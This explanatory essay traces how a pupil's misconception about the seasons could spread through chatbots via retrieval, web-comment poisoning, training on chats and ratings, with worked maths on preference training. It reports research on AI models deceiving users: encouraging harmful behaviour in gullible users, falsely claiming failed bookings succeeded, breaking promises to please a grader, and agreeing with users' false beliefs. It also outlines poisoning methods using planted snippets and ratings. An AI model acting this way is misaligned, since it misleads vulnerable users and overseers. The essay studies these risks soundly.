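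On Tuesday another pupil asks which way the water moves. The software retrieves both the glossary line and a textbook passage that gives the correct direction. Whether the chatbot then answers correctly depends heavily on the model. Xiang and colleagues tested conflicts between verified evidence and a user's memories. With the same memory system, Qwen3-8B answered 26 percent correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83 percent. Suppose the pupil's chatbot follows the glossary.

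On Wednesday a third pupil asks the chatbot for a revision sheet and saves it in the class folder, which the chatbot also searches. There are now two wrong documents that appear to confirm each other.

The teacher notices the error on Thursday and corrects the glossary. The chatbot can still retrieve the old line until the software updates its index, and it can retrieve the revision sheet until someone deletes it. By Friday both are gone, and new conversations draw only on the textbook and the corrected glossary. If the pupil reopens Tuesday's conversation, the wrong answer is still there, and it might also be in a pupil's saved memory. The glossary could not have affected pupils at other schools.

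### Comments on public pages

A chatbot that searches the web draws on a collection that almost anyone can add to. False text there can mislead the chatbot even if the writer meant no harm. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

In June 2026, news reports such as *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit") (Antipov, 2026) described Cornell research in which short comments swayed AI search. The primary paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), is about deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations.

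The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as brunch restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a cable subscription, through Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, three open systems that used GPT-4o-mini to write reports. For each system and topic, they chose the user-written page that the system's searches returned most often. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting something fictional to that page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows. They posted nothing online.

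| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report mentioned the fictional item, when the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report mentioned the fictional item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two:

P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention, given that the page was returned)

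The middle row shows the paper's headline success rate of 38 to 51 percent. Over all runs, the fictional item appeared in about a fifth to more than a third of the reports, which is still a lot for 13 words.

Results varied widely by topic. When the search returned the altered page, between 45 and 100 percent of reports on roadside assistance mentioned the fictional service, but at most 30 percent of those on cryptocurrency mentioned the fictional investment. Searches on weight-loss supplements never returned the page, perhaps because health authorities' sites dominated the results. School science may be similar, since many textbooks and museums explain the seasons online. But if a class glossary is in a collection of a few dozen documents, a search for osmosis would return it nearly every time.

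Antipov's title goes further than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test the attack on ChatGPT or Gemini, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web. They only counted which sources the companies' research agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. The experiment also assumed a comment would survive moderation and reach the search engine's index. But moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind after a draft of the paper came out. In a follow-up test with 460 questions about supplements, a single altered page led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

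Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack on Co-STORM. An automated quality score for its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the reports drew on fewer sources and lost useful advice along with the bad. Filtering out text that looked unnatural failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments.

### Who is affected, and for how long

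| Where the error is | Whose answers it can affect | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | One account holder's | The account holder |
| Class document | Those of everyone who uses the course chatbot | The teacher or anyone else with editing rights |
| Public web page | Those of anyone whose question brings up the page | The author, the site's owner or its moderators |

A person can read and delete a false sentence in saved memory, a course document or a web page, but not one that has influenced a model's weights. The deletion takes effect once the software updates its index, unless someone has copied the sentence elsewhere. However, a shared error can reach many people as soon as the software indexes it, without anyone training a new model or running tests before release.

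Errors can also last because nobody checks a source that is open to inspection. One editor on Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. Some people rely on volume instead. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website, posing as an American think tank, that published over half a million words in nine days to push chatbots toward pro-Israel arguments. A pupil's saved memory affects far fewer people, but usually only the pupil can check it, so a wrong note could keep misleading them long after a teacher would have corrected the class glossary.

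## Which student conversations become training data

A student's mistake can change a chatbot's weights only if a company trains a model on text that contains it. Whether a company trains on a chat depends mainly on the kind of account. Developers generally leave out chats from business accounts, and often school accounts, unless the organisation agrees to share them. Most train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. If a pupil types the distance theory of the seasons into a school ChatGPT account in class and into a free one at home, OpenAI's default settings make only the second chat available for training.

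### What six developers allow themselves to do

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six American developers that together have, by some estimates, nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to pages about the chatbot. They also opened new accounts to find the documents that users see when they sign up. They labelled passages in 28 documents by hand, recording, for example, what data a company collects and how long it keeps it. A second team member checked each person's labels.

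King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that the company may keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Anthropic was asking users to opt in when the researchers collected the policies, but it announced a change in August 2025, before they published.

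The finding about children is less certain. King and colleagues write that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. These seem to be Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google, which did so only if a teenager opted in. The researchers inferred this for the first three because those companies accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating children's chats differently. The paper is also inconsistent about Amazon, because its table lists the company as not allowing accounts for 13- to 18-year-olds. Anthropic accepted only adults, and Microsoft excluded under-18s from training.

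All of this concerns what companies allow themselves to do. Their policies mostly state that they "may" use chats, and King and colleagues assume that they do unless a company rules it out. That assumption is sensible for anyone deciding what to type, but it's weak evidence that any particular chat was used for training, because a company could have the right to use a billion conversations and train on a small fraction of them.

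A company can also use a chat without training a model to produce any of its text. Google's stated purposes for using chats include measuring how people use Gemini and learning which model should handle which request. An outsider could not easily check how a given chat affected a model, because, as King and colleagues note, it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data.

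OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that sharing their content helps its models become more accurate, which is the opposite of what the worried teacher claims. It gives no measurements there, so this isn't evidence against the teacher's worry.

### The terms in late 2026

The table gives the current terms of four of the companies, except for rules marked as dating from 2025. "On" means the company may train on the chats.

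| Company and date of terms | Personal accounts | School, business and developer accounts | Chats that a user rates after opting out | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (help pages, August to December 2026) | On by default | Off by default | May use the whole conversation | On by default for teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's |
| Google (13 and 26 October 2026) | On while the Keep Activity setting is on | Separate terms may apply | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Off unless the teenager turns it on (2025) |
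| Anthropic (privacy policy, 8 July 2026) | On unless the user turns it off | Separate commercial terms | May use the whole conversation | No accounts (2025) |
| Microsoft, updated Copilot app (18 August 2026) | Off for foundation models | Off for foundation models | No opt-out needed | Off for foundation models |

The finding about all six developers is out of date, as Microsoft's row shows. Microsoft now says it doesn't use prompts, responses or files from its updated personal app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. With the older app, it trained on adults' chats by default in many countries. The new wording doesn't rule out training smaller, specialised models on chats, but a pupil's misconception would be unlikely to reach other users through them.

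The other three companies still train on personal chats by default. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* (Christakis) reports the same about them and about Grok and DeepSeek, two chatbots that King and colleagues left out. Anthropic describes its setting as a choice to "allow" training. Wheeler (2025) calls it an opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, because Anthropic may use the chats unless the user turns the setting off.

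Whether a student's conversations become training data depends more on the type of account than on where the student uses it. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of early November 2026, lists Free, Plus and Pro accounts as sharing data by default, and Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts as not sharing it. A pupil who uses ChatGPT at school without signing in has a separate setting, which is stored in the browser. On Microsoft's system, people can switch between personal and work accounts in one app, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps* (2026) reports that no data passes between the accounts.

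Many tutoring programs use a developer account to send text to a model through an API, a connection between pieces of software. OpenAI doesn't train on text sent this way by default, although the company that makes the tutoring program may use it for its own purposes. Anthropic's consumer terms don't cover business and developer accounts. According to DeleteMe's *Claude privacy settings guide*, Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' chats unless they send feedback or otherwise give permission.

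OpenAI has published conflicting defaults for whether teenagers' chats may help train models. Parents can choose this setting if they link their accounts to those of their children aged 13 or over. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the default as off in August 2026, but its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on in November. The company may have changed the setting or corrected an error on the page. The default matters because most people never change one.

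Opting out has limits too. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. Deleting a chat may also come too late. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the user's account and identity. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a broader exception, under which users' Gemini settings don't control whether Google turns their chats into anonymised data for improving its services.

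Rating a chatbot's reply can allow the provider to train on a conversation even if the user has opted out. Suppose a pupil has turned training off, insists that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July, and gives the chatbot's correction a thumbs down. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, including the pupil's mistake. Christakis found that at least two providers let a single click override the opt-out without warning the user. The rating itself can also be used for training.

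Temporary chats are a more dependable way to keep a mistake out of training data. OpenAI and Google don't train on them, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives the same rule for its incognito chats. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat loses this protection if the user saves it. Turning off saved memory doesn't keep chats out of training, because ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training.

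### From an eligible chat to a training example

Companies probably select only some of the chats they are allowed to use for training, but they disclose only part of what they do. Google says its reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, but doesn't say how large the subset is or how it chooses them. None of the three companies that train on personal chats discloses what share ends up in training. ChatGPT alone had 700 million users by August 2025, so OpenAI probably doesn't use everything they wrote.

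The companies say more about removing personal data. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal data in its training datasets. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes separating chats from users' email addresses and other identifiers, then filtering or obscuring sensitive details. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. These measures protect the student's privacy but don't make the text more accurate. If a pupil writes "I'm Priya from Leeds and I think summer is when we're nearest the Sun", a perfect privacy filter would remove the name and perhaps the city but leave the mistake about the Sun.

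Filtering for quality is more likely to catch the mistake. OpenAI describes filters that remove spam, hate speech and adult content from the public web text it collects. It doesn't describe a filter for factual errors, or say whether it applies the same filters to chats. A company has good reason to discard chats that are garbled, abusive or very short, and probably does. But a polite, well-spelled conversation that gives the wrong cause of the seasons could easily pass such a filter.

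Google's human review comes closer to a factual check. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were "low quality, inaccurate or harmful" and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If Gemini had endorsed the distance theory and a reviewer noticed, the corrected chat could help train the model not to repeat the error. A chat with a bad answer may therefore be more useful for improving the model than one with a good answer. However, Google doesn't say how often reviewers miss errors, and a reviewer who shares a misconception would probably miss it.

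OpenAI doesn't say whether its removal of duplicate text covers chats. Even if it does, it would be a weak defence against shared errors. It might reduce a hundred pasted copies of the same wrong worksheet sentence to one or a few, but if a hundred pupils explained the same misconception in their own words, their explanations would probably all remain because the wording differs.

A company can also keep a student's question and replace the answer. OpenAI says that it uses its models to generate prompts and other training materials, and larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data for the open models that Yang and colleagues tested. Having a strong model write a new reply to a real student's message would be a small step further. The student would then influence which questions the next model is trained on, while the stronger model would supply the answers it learns from. No company in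 the table has confirmed that it does this with users' chats, but it would be cheap and would remove many of the old chatbot's mistakes.

### Which words the model learns to write

Even if a chat reaches training unchanged, the model may not learn to write what the student wrote. When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, they commonly use loss masking, which means that they count the penalty for wrong predictions only on the chatbot's words. The training procedure adds up

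penalty = Σ *m* × (−log *p*)

over all the words in the conversation. The term −log *p* is the same penalty as in pretraining, and *m* is 1 for the chatbot's words and 0 for the student's.

Suppose a student in England writes, "It's hot in July because the Earth is closer to the Sun." The chatbot replies, "The Earth is actually farther from the Sun in July. The tilt of its axis causes the seasons." If the model being trained gave "closer" a probability of 0.1 in the student's sentence and "tilt" a probability of 0.6 in the reply, the penalties, using natural logarithms, are 2.30 for "closer" and 0.51 for "tilt".

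Without masking, training would make both words more probable in their places, with a larger adjustment for "closer" because the model had predicted it less well. Masking multiplies the 2.30 loss for "closer" by zero, so training still makes "tilt" more probable but doesn't train the model to write the student's sentence.

The model still reads that sentence, because it predicts each word of the reply from everything before it. In this case, it learns to correct a student who states the distance theory. A wrong statement with a good reply is useful training material, because a model trained only on conversations with correct students would get less practice at disagreeing with mistaken ones.

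Pretraining normally has no such mask. If the student posts the same sentence on a public forum and OpenAI collects the page, the model is trained to predict every word on it, whoever wrote it. That includes any correction further down the page, so the model learns that people write both the mistake and the correction. In the earlier calculation, the forum post raises the number of distance sentences from 50 to 51. A masked chat in which the chatbot corrects the student leaves the number at 50 and adds another example of the right answer.

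It's unclear how far this protects commercial chatbots, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't say in their data-use pages whether they mask users' words. OpenAI says it may use different types of information at different stages, but doesn't specify which stages use chats. If a company put whole chats into pretraining, the model would learn from the student's sentence just as it does when the sentence is on the forum.

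Masking also can't help when the chatbot's reply repeats the mistake. If the reply had been "Exactly, we're closer to the Sun in July", those would be the chatbot's words, and training would make them more probable. A reply can also repeat a mistake without openly agreeing with it. For example, if a pupil asks the chatbot to improve the grammar of a paragraph about the seasons and it leaves the distance theory in place, the false explanation becomes part of the reply.

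Chatbots may give way fairly often when a student insists, as they did in perhaps a fifth of Kasneci and Kasneci's test dialogues. If a company trained its next model on replies from such conversations without selecting among them, the model would learn to give way about as often as the old one, so the fault would persist but not necessarily get worse. It would be more likely to get worse if the company favoured replies in which the chatbot gave way, for instance because students had rated them highly.

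## How ratings and corrections change what a model says

A student's thumbs up for a wrong explanation can influence the next model through preference training, even if the student's own words are never used as training text. How much influence it has depends on how many people rate the same way, how closely training follows their ratings and what else the company rewards.

### From a reaction to new weights

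Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe using these hearts to train new versions of a Llama 3 model.

They trained a separate, smaller language model, called a reward model, on a million conversations, about 100,000 of which had received a heart. The reward model predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart, and this prediction serves as the reward signal. It can score any reply, including those no user has seen. One pupil's heart therefore affects the chatbot only by slightly shifting these predictions.

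The chatbot's model then wrote four replies to each prompt. Training made the highest-scoring reply more likely, while a penalty kept the model from moving too far from the original. Two other reward models, which had learned from expert annotators, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. Meta then tested each new version on at least a million prompts from live users.

When hearts had a weight of 0.1, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, users gave 9.7 percent more hearts, and the average helpfulness score fell by about 4 percent. With a weight of 0.3, users gave 28 percent more hearts, and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. The replies became more cheerful. The model also learned to say goodbye when there was no reason to, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent.

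Training on users' heart reactions affected the model's tone more than its factual accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they expected it to improve only tone or style. It would have done little to spread a misconception about the seasons, but it couldn't reward the correct explanation either. The fall in helpfulness is a reason not to rely too heavily on users' reactions, but it isn't a measured fall in accuracy, because the helpfulness score came from a reward model.

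### When some of the raters are wrong

Ratings can affect a model's factual accuracy more directly when raters choose between a right answer and a wrong one. For example, raters might compare two explanations of the seasons, Earth's tilt (right) and its distance from the Sun (wrong), and a fraction *e* of them might prefer the wrong one.

Developers commonly turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that

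P(a rater prefers the right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the reward for the right answer minus the reward for the wrong one. With enough ratings, the fitted probability matches the actual share of raters who prefer the right answer, which is 1 − *e*. Solving for the gap gives

gap = ln((1 − *e*) / *e*)

If a fifth of the raters are wrong, the right answer's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If half are wrong, the two rewards are equal. If more than half are wrong, the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

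Training then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty has a strength, *b*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / *b*). Dividing the result for the right answer by the result for the wrong one gives

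new odds = old odds × exp(gap / *b*) = old odds × ((1 − *e*) / *e*)^(1/*b*)

Suppose the model gives the right answer 80 percent of the time before this training, which is odds of 4 to 1. The table shows how often it would give the right answer after it.

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Accuracy with a strong penalty (*b* = 1) | Accuracy with a weak penalty (*b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | over 99.99% |
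| 45% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 6% |

In the bottom row, 40 percent of raters are right and 60 percent are wrong, a ratio of 0.667. With the strong penalty, the odds of a correct answer fall from 4 to 2.67, so the model is still right 73 percent of the time. With the weak penalty, training raises the ratio to the tenth power, which is 0.017. The odds then fall to 0.07 and accuracy to 6 percent.

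The right-hand column is closer to normal practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and report that developers typically set the penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. Their concern is with opinions. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and 80 percent of people prefer one of them, training with a penalty of 0.1 makes the model give that answer 99.9999 percent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that with no penalty, a model would give only the majority's answer.

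This exaggeration of the majority is often useful for questions of fact. A rater who clicks at random is wrong half the time, so if 90 percent of raters clicked at random and the other 10 percent knew the answer, *e* would be 0.45. The right answer would get only a slightly higher reward, but with the weak penalty accuracy would still rise from 80 to 97 percent. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote that removes random error. In one preference dataset they used, raters disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and much of this was probably noise.

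When ratings are noisy, developers need more of them to find the true majority. If each rater had a 45 percent chance of choosing wrongly, the wrong answer would get most of the votes about a quarter of the time with ten raters, but less than once in a thousand times with 1,000.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that most raters share. If 60 percent of the people who rate explanations of the seasons believe that summer comes when Earth is closer to the Sun, a larger sample will only measure that wrong majority more precisely. The ratings will then favor the wrong explanation, whereas scattered errors would only weaken the preference for the right one.

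### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes only two possible answers, enough ratings to know *e* exactly, and training that reaches the best solution. It also treats the question in isolation, whereas a real reward model learns from many subjects at once. The model may therefore learn to generally give higher scores to answers that sound like a textbook, which would favour tilt, or to short and confident answers, which might favour distance.

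Users usually rate one reply rather than compare two, but this may matter little. In a test on public data, Han and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ratings of single replies was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on comparisons between two.

How often the model was right before training matters much more. If it had started out right 99.9 percent of the time, training it with the weak penalty and 60 percent of raters wrong would still leave it right about 95 percent of the time. Most current models probably start out this accurate on the seasons, though not on obscure subjects.

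Above all, the calculation assumes that no other reward signal acts. Suppose a company gives user ratings a weight of 0.3 and expert ratings a weight of 0.7, and that 60 percent of users but only 10 percent of experts prefer the wrong answer. The combined gap is

0.7 × ln 9 + 0.3 × ln(0.667) = 1.54 − 0.12 = 1.42

This is positive, so the right answer earns the higher reward. Accuracy would rise from 80 to 94 percent even with the strong penalty. With these invented figures, user ratings would need about 84 percent of the total weight to cancel out the experts. Han and colleagues kept the weight on hearts well below that on helpfulness, and they advise checking factual accuracy separately before releasing a model.

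### Rating the answer to one's own question

The fraction *e* is the share of raters who are wrong, which can be much higher than the share of the whole population who are wrong. Somebody who asks "Why is it hotter when we're closer to the Sun?" probably believes the distance theory already. People who know better rarely ask, so they rarely rate the reply.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that ratings favour agreement most strongly when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) An independent annotator may not share the writer's misconception, but a student who gives a thumbs up or down is always rating a reply to their own message. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, but it is plausible. If true, it would make students'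 ratings a worse guide to the truth than those of paid annotators with similar knowledge.

Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models score replies that agree with a user's wrong belief above replies that correct it. They took factual questions, added a wrong belief to each, and had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies got a higher average score.

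The researchers then had a program pick the highest-scoring of several replies to each question. Picking from more replies led to more agreement with the user's mistake on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and to more corrections on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful about one subject and more agreeable about another. This fits the uneven effects Yang and colleagues found and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

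In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, not on how many comparisons favour each. A few comparisons that raters decide overwhelmingly for correction can therefore outweigh many that they decide narrowly for agreement. For example, if most students slightly prefer to hear that they are right but almost all of them reject an obviously absurd endorsement, the reward may still favour correction overall.

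They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But the method depends on a reliable way to detect such endorsements, and they haven't tried it in training.

### Corrections in the user's own words

A thumbs down doesn't show what was wrong with a reply, but users often explain by pointing out a wrong date or asking for a missing label on a graph. Such corrections could make the next model more accurate, but researchers disagree about how well this works.

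Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real chats. WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free use of a chatbot, and LMSYS from a website where visitors compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. More than half of those messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

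Praise was also a doubtful guide to quality. In both collections, the messages that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the chatbot for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, the prompts behind praised replies were also the worst written, and many were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow clear and demanding prompts. A company that rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward quite different behaviour depending on where it collected its chats.

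Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models to favour replies that drew praise and avoid replies that drew complaints. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations scored out of 10, Mistral-7B improved from 3.1 to 3.9 when trained on the LMSYS chats and to 5.1 when trained on the WildChat chats. Vicuna-7B stayed at about 6.1. On WildBench, a test with longer and harder tasks, Vicuna-7B fell from 26 to 21 with LMSYS training and to 24 with WildChat training.

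Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of users' complaints for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies users had complained about, either with the complaint in its context or from scratch, then trained small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. They conclude that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

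Some of that noise came from the researchers' method. They used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in large numbers of chats by labelling each message as positive, negative or neither. It was right only 55 percent of the time on the conversations they had labelled by hand, so many of the training examples may have misrepresented what users meant.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) defend user feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise each of 1,000 real chatbot replies that users had criticised, once with the criticism and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision addressed the user's complaint. Including the criticism raised the share of successful revisions from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

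For the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers showed both revisions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time without the complaint, and asked which was better. It chose the revision made with feedback in only 34 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 percent of Qwen3-8B's. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have influenced the judge's choices. A model also tends to miss the same kinds of faults in other replies that it can't find in its own.

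The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model fix a particular fault. Liu and colleagues tested whether feedback improves replies overall, as scored by a reward model and GPT-4. If such scoring often misses fixes, it will underrate training that teaches a model to make them.

The papers also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded all praise and kept only the criticism that a model classified as relevant to anyone asking the same question, about 48 percent of all criticism. They didn't train any model, so they can't rule out that training on feedback does harm. Together, the papers suggest that specific corrections are useful and that praise needs careful filtering. The judges' blind spot doesn't explain the improper requests behind some of the praise.

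Neither paper shows what happens when the user is wrong. In the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had no answer key, so they counted a revision as a repair if it did what the user asked. A model that replaced tilt with distance because a student insisted could have passed. In a human check of these verdicts, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.24. It was 0.81 in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted known errors in good replies and wrote accurate feedback about them. In that experiment, feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 86 to 96 percent, and even telling the model only that something was wrong helped a little.

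### Training directly on follow-up messages

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the work that trained models on users' follow-up messages, gives more direct evidence about accuracy. Its method compares two probabilities for each word of a reply:

signal = log *p*(word, given the follow-up) − log *p*(word, without it)

Training makes a word more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. When a user responds to a draft email by asking for a more formal one, the word "Hey" in the draft gets a strongly negative signal. When the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, the signal is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

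Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and its score on the MMLU-Pro test rose from 62.5 to 63.3 percent. When they trained it on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, it scored 62.4 percent. Training on ordinary users' messages, including their mistakes, therefore did not measurably harm the model's general knowledge.

Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the selected conversations lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2 percent. With the method based on follow-ups, it scored 58.0 percent.

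A model that gives way easily in conversation would also learn more from a mistaken correction, because the method's signal measures how far a follow-up changes the model's answer. A broad test would not reveal this weakness. In Arvin's example, a student's wrong suggestion cut the probability of the right answer from 63.7 to 1 percent. If a follow-up had the same effect, the signal for the right answer would be log(0.01/0.637), or −4.2, which would push the model strongly away from that answer. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from feedback meant to mislead. It also can't recognise an honest mistake.

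One response is to sort feedback before training on it. The method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* has a model split each message into separate points. Requirements that any correct reply must meet change the model's default behaviour, while preferences apply only in similar situations. The method ignores the rest. When Qwen3-8B sorted real chats, about 19 percent of the points were requirements, 43 percent were preferences and 38 percent were unusable. After training on such data, a 14-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score changed by only 0.11 points.

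The model that decides which user corrections to ignore is also the one that will learn from the result. It should ignore a student's claim that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, because the claim conflicts with an answer it already gets right. It is more likely to accept a false correction on a subject where its own answers are less reliable.

### A small group of easily misled users

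If a model can distinguish careful raters from careless ones, it can learn to treat the two groups differently, so a careful majority doesn't always protect a careless minority.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at a conference in 2025). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to the users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and training favoured the highest-rated replies.

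In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Users whose background suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while still advising the other 98 percent properly.

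The *e* in the earlier calculation has a separate value for each kind of context. It was close to 1 for messages from gullible users and close to 0 for the rest, so averaging over all users would have hidden the problem. A school chatbot could in principle learn the same kind of distinction, agreeing with pupils who sound sure of the distance theory but explaining the tilt correctly to a teacher who asks a neutral question. The teacher would then find nothing wrong when testing it in a new conversation.

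Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem in the experiment. When 2 percent of users were gullible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the model's behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and the model had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped most of these false claims, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead.

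These early results show what can happen rather than what usually does. The models were small (the largest had 27 billion weights), the gullible users behaved consistently, and user ratings were the main reward in training. Real feedback is much messier. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* rated feedback as fully usable in 97 percent of tasks with simulated users but only 50 percent of tasks with real ones. A company would also have other reward signals, though Williams and colleagues' experience with safety examples is a reason not to assume these would be enough.

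Later work has studied whether larger models learn to seek high scores from whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other claimed that the grader rewards honesty while the leaders prefer finishing the task.

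The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In a group of coding tests, later versions also favored the grader's supposed preferences more when these conflicted with users' preferences.

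This training used no ratings from the public, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Still, the results suggest that longer training can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts its grader will reward. If the grader is a reward model trained on students' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, such a model may respond to a misconception with the answer students like. The same tendency would favour the correct explanation if the grader checks answers against a textbook.

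## How few false examples deliberate poisoning needs

Researchers have several times planted false claims in language models with a few hundred examples, which shows that correct text doesn't always outweigh errors. Deliberate poisoning is the strongest case for the third premise, because an attacker can repeat one claim as often as necessary and choose a subject on which the model has little other training text.

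### Planting a claim with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a chatbot using only the prompts and ratings that any ordinary user can submit. A user can't write the chatbot's replies, so the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives the false statement a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. The random choice matters because rewarding a reply that the chatbot was already certain to give would change very little.

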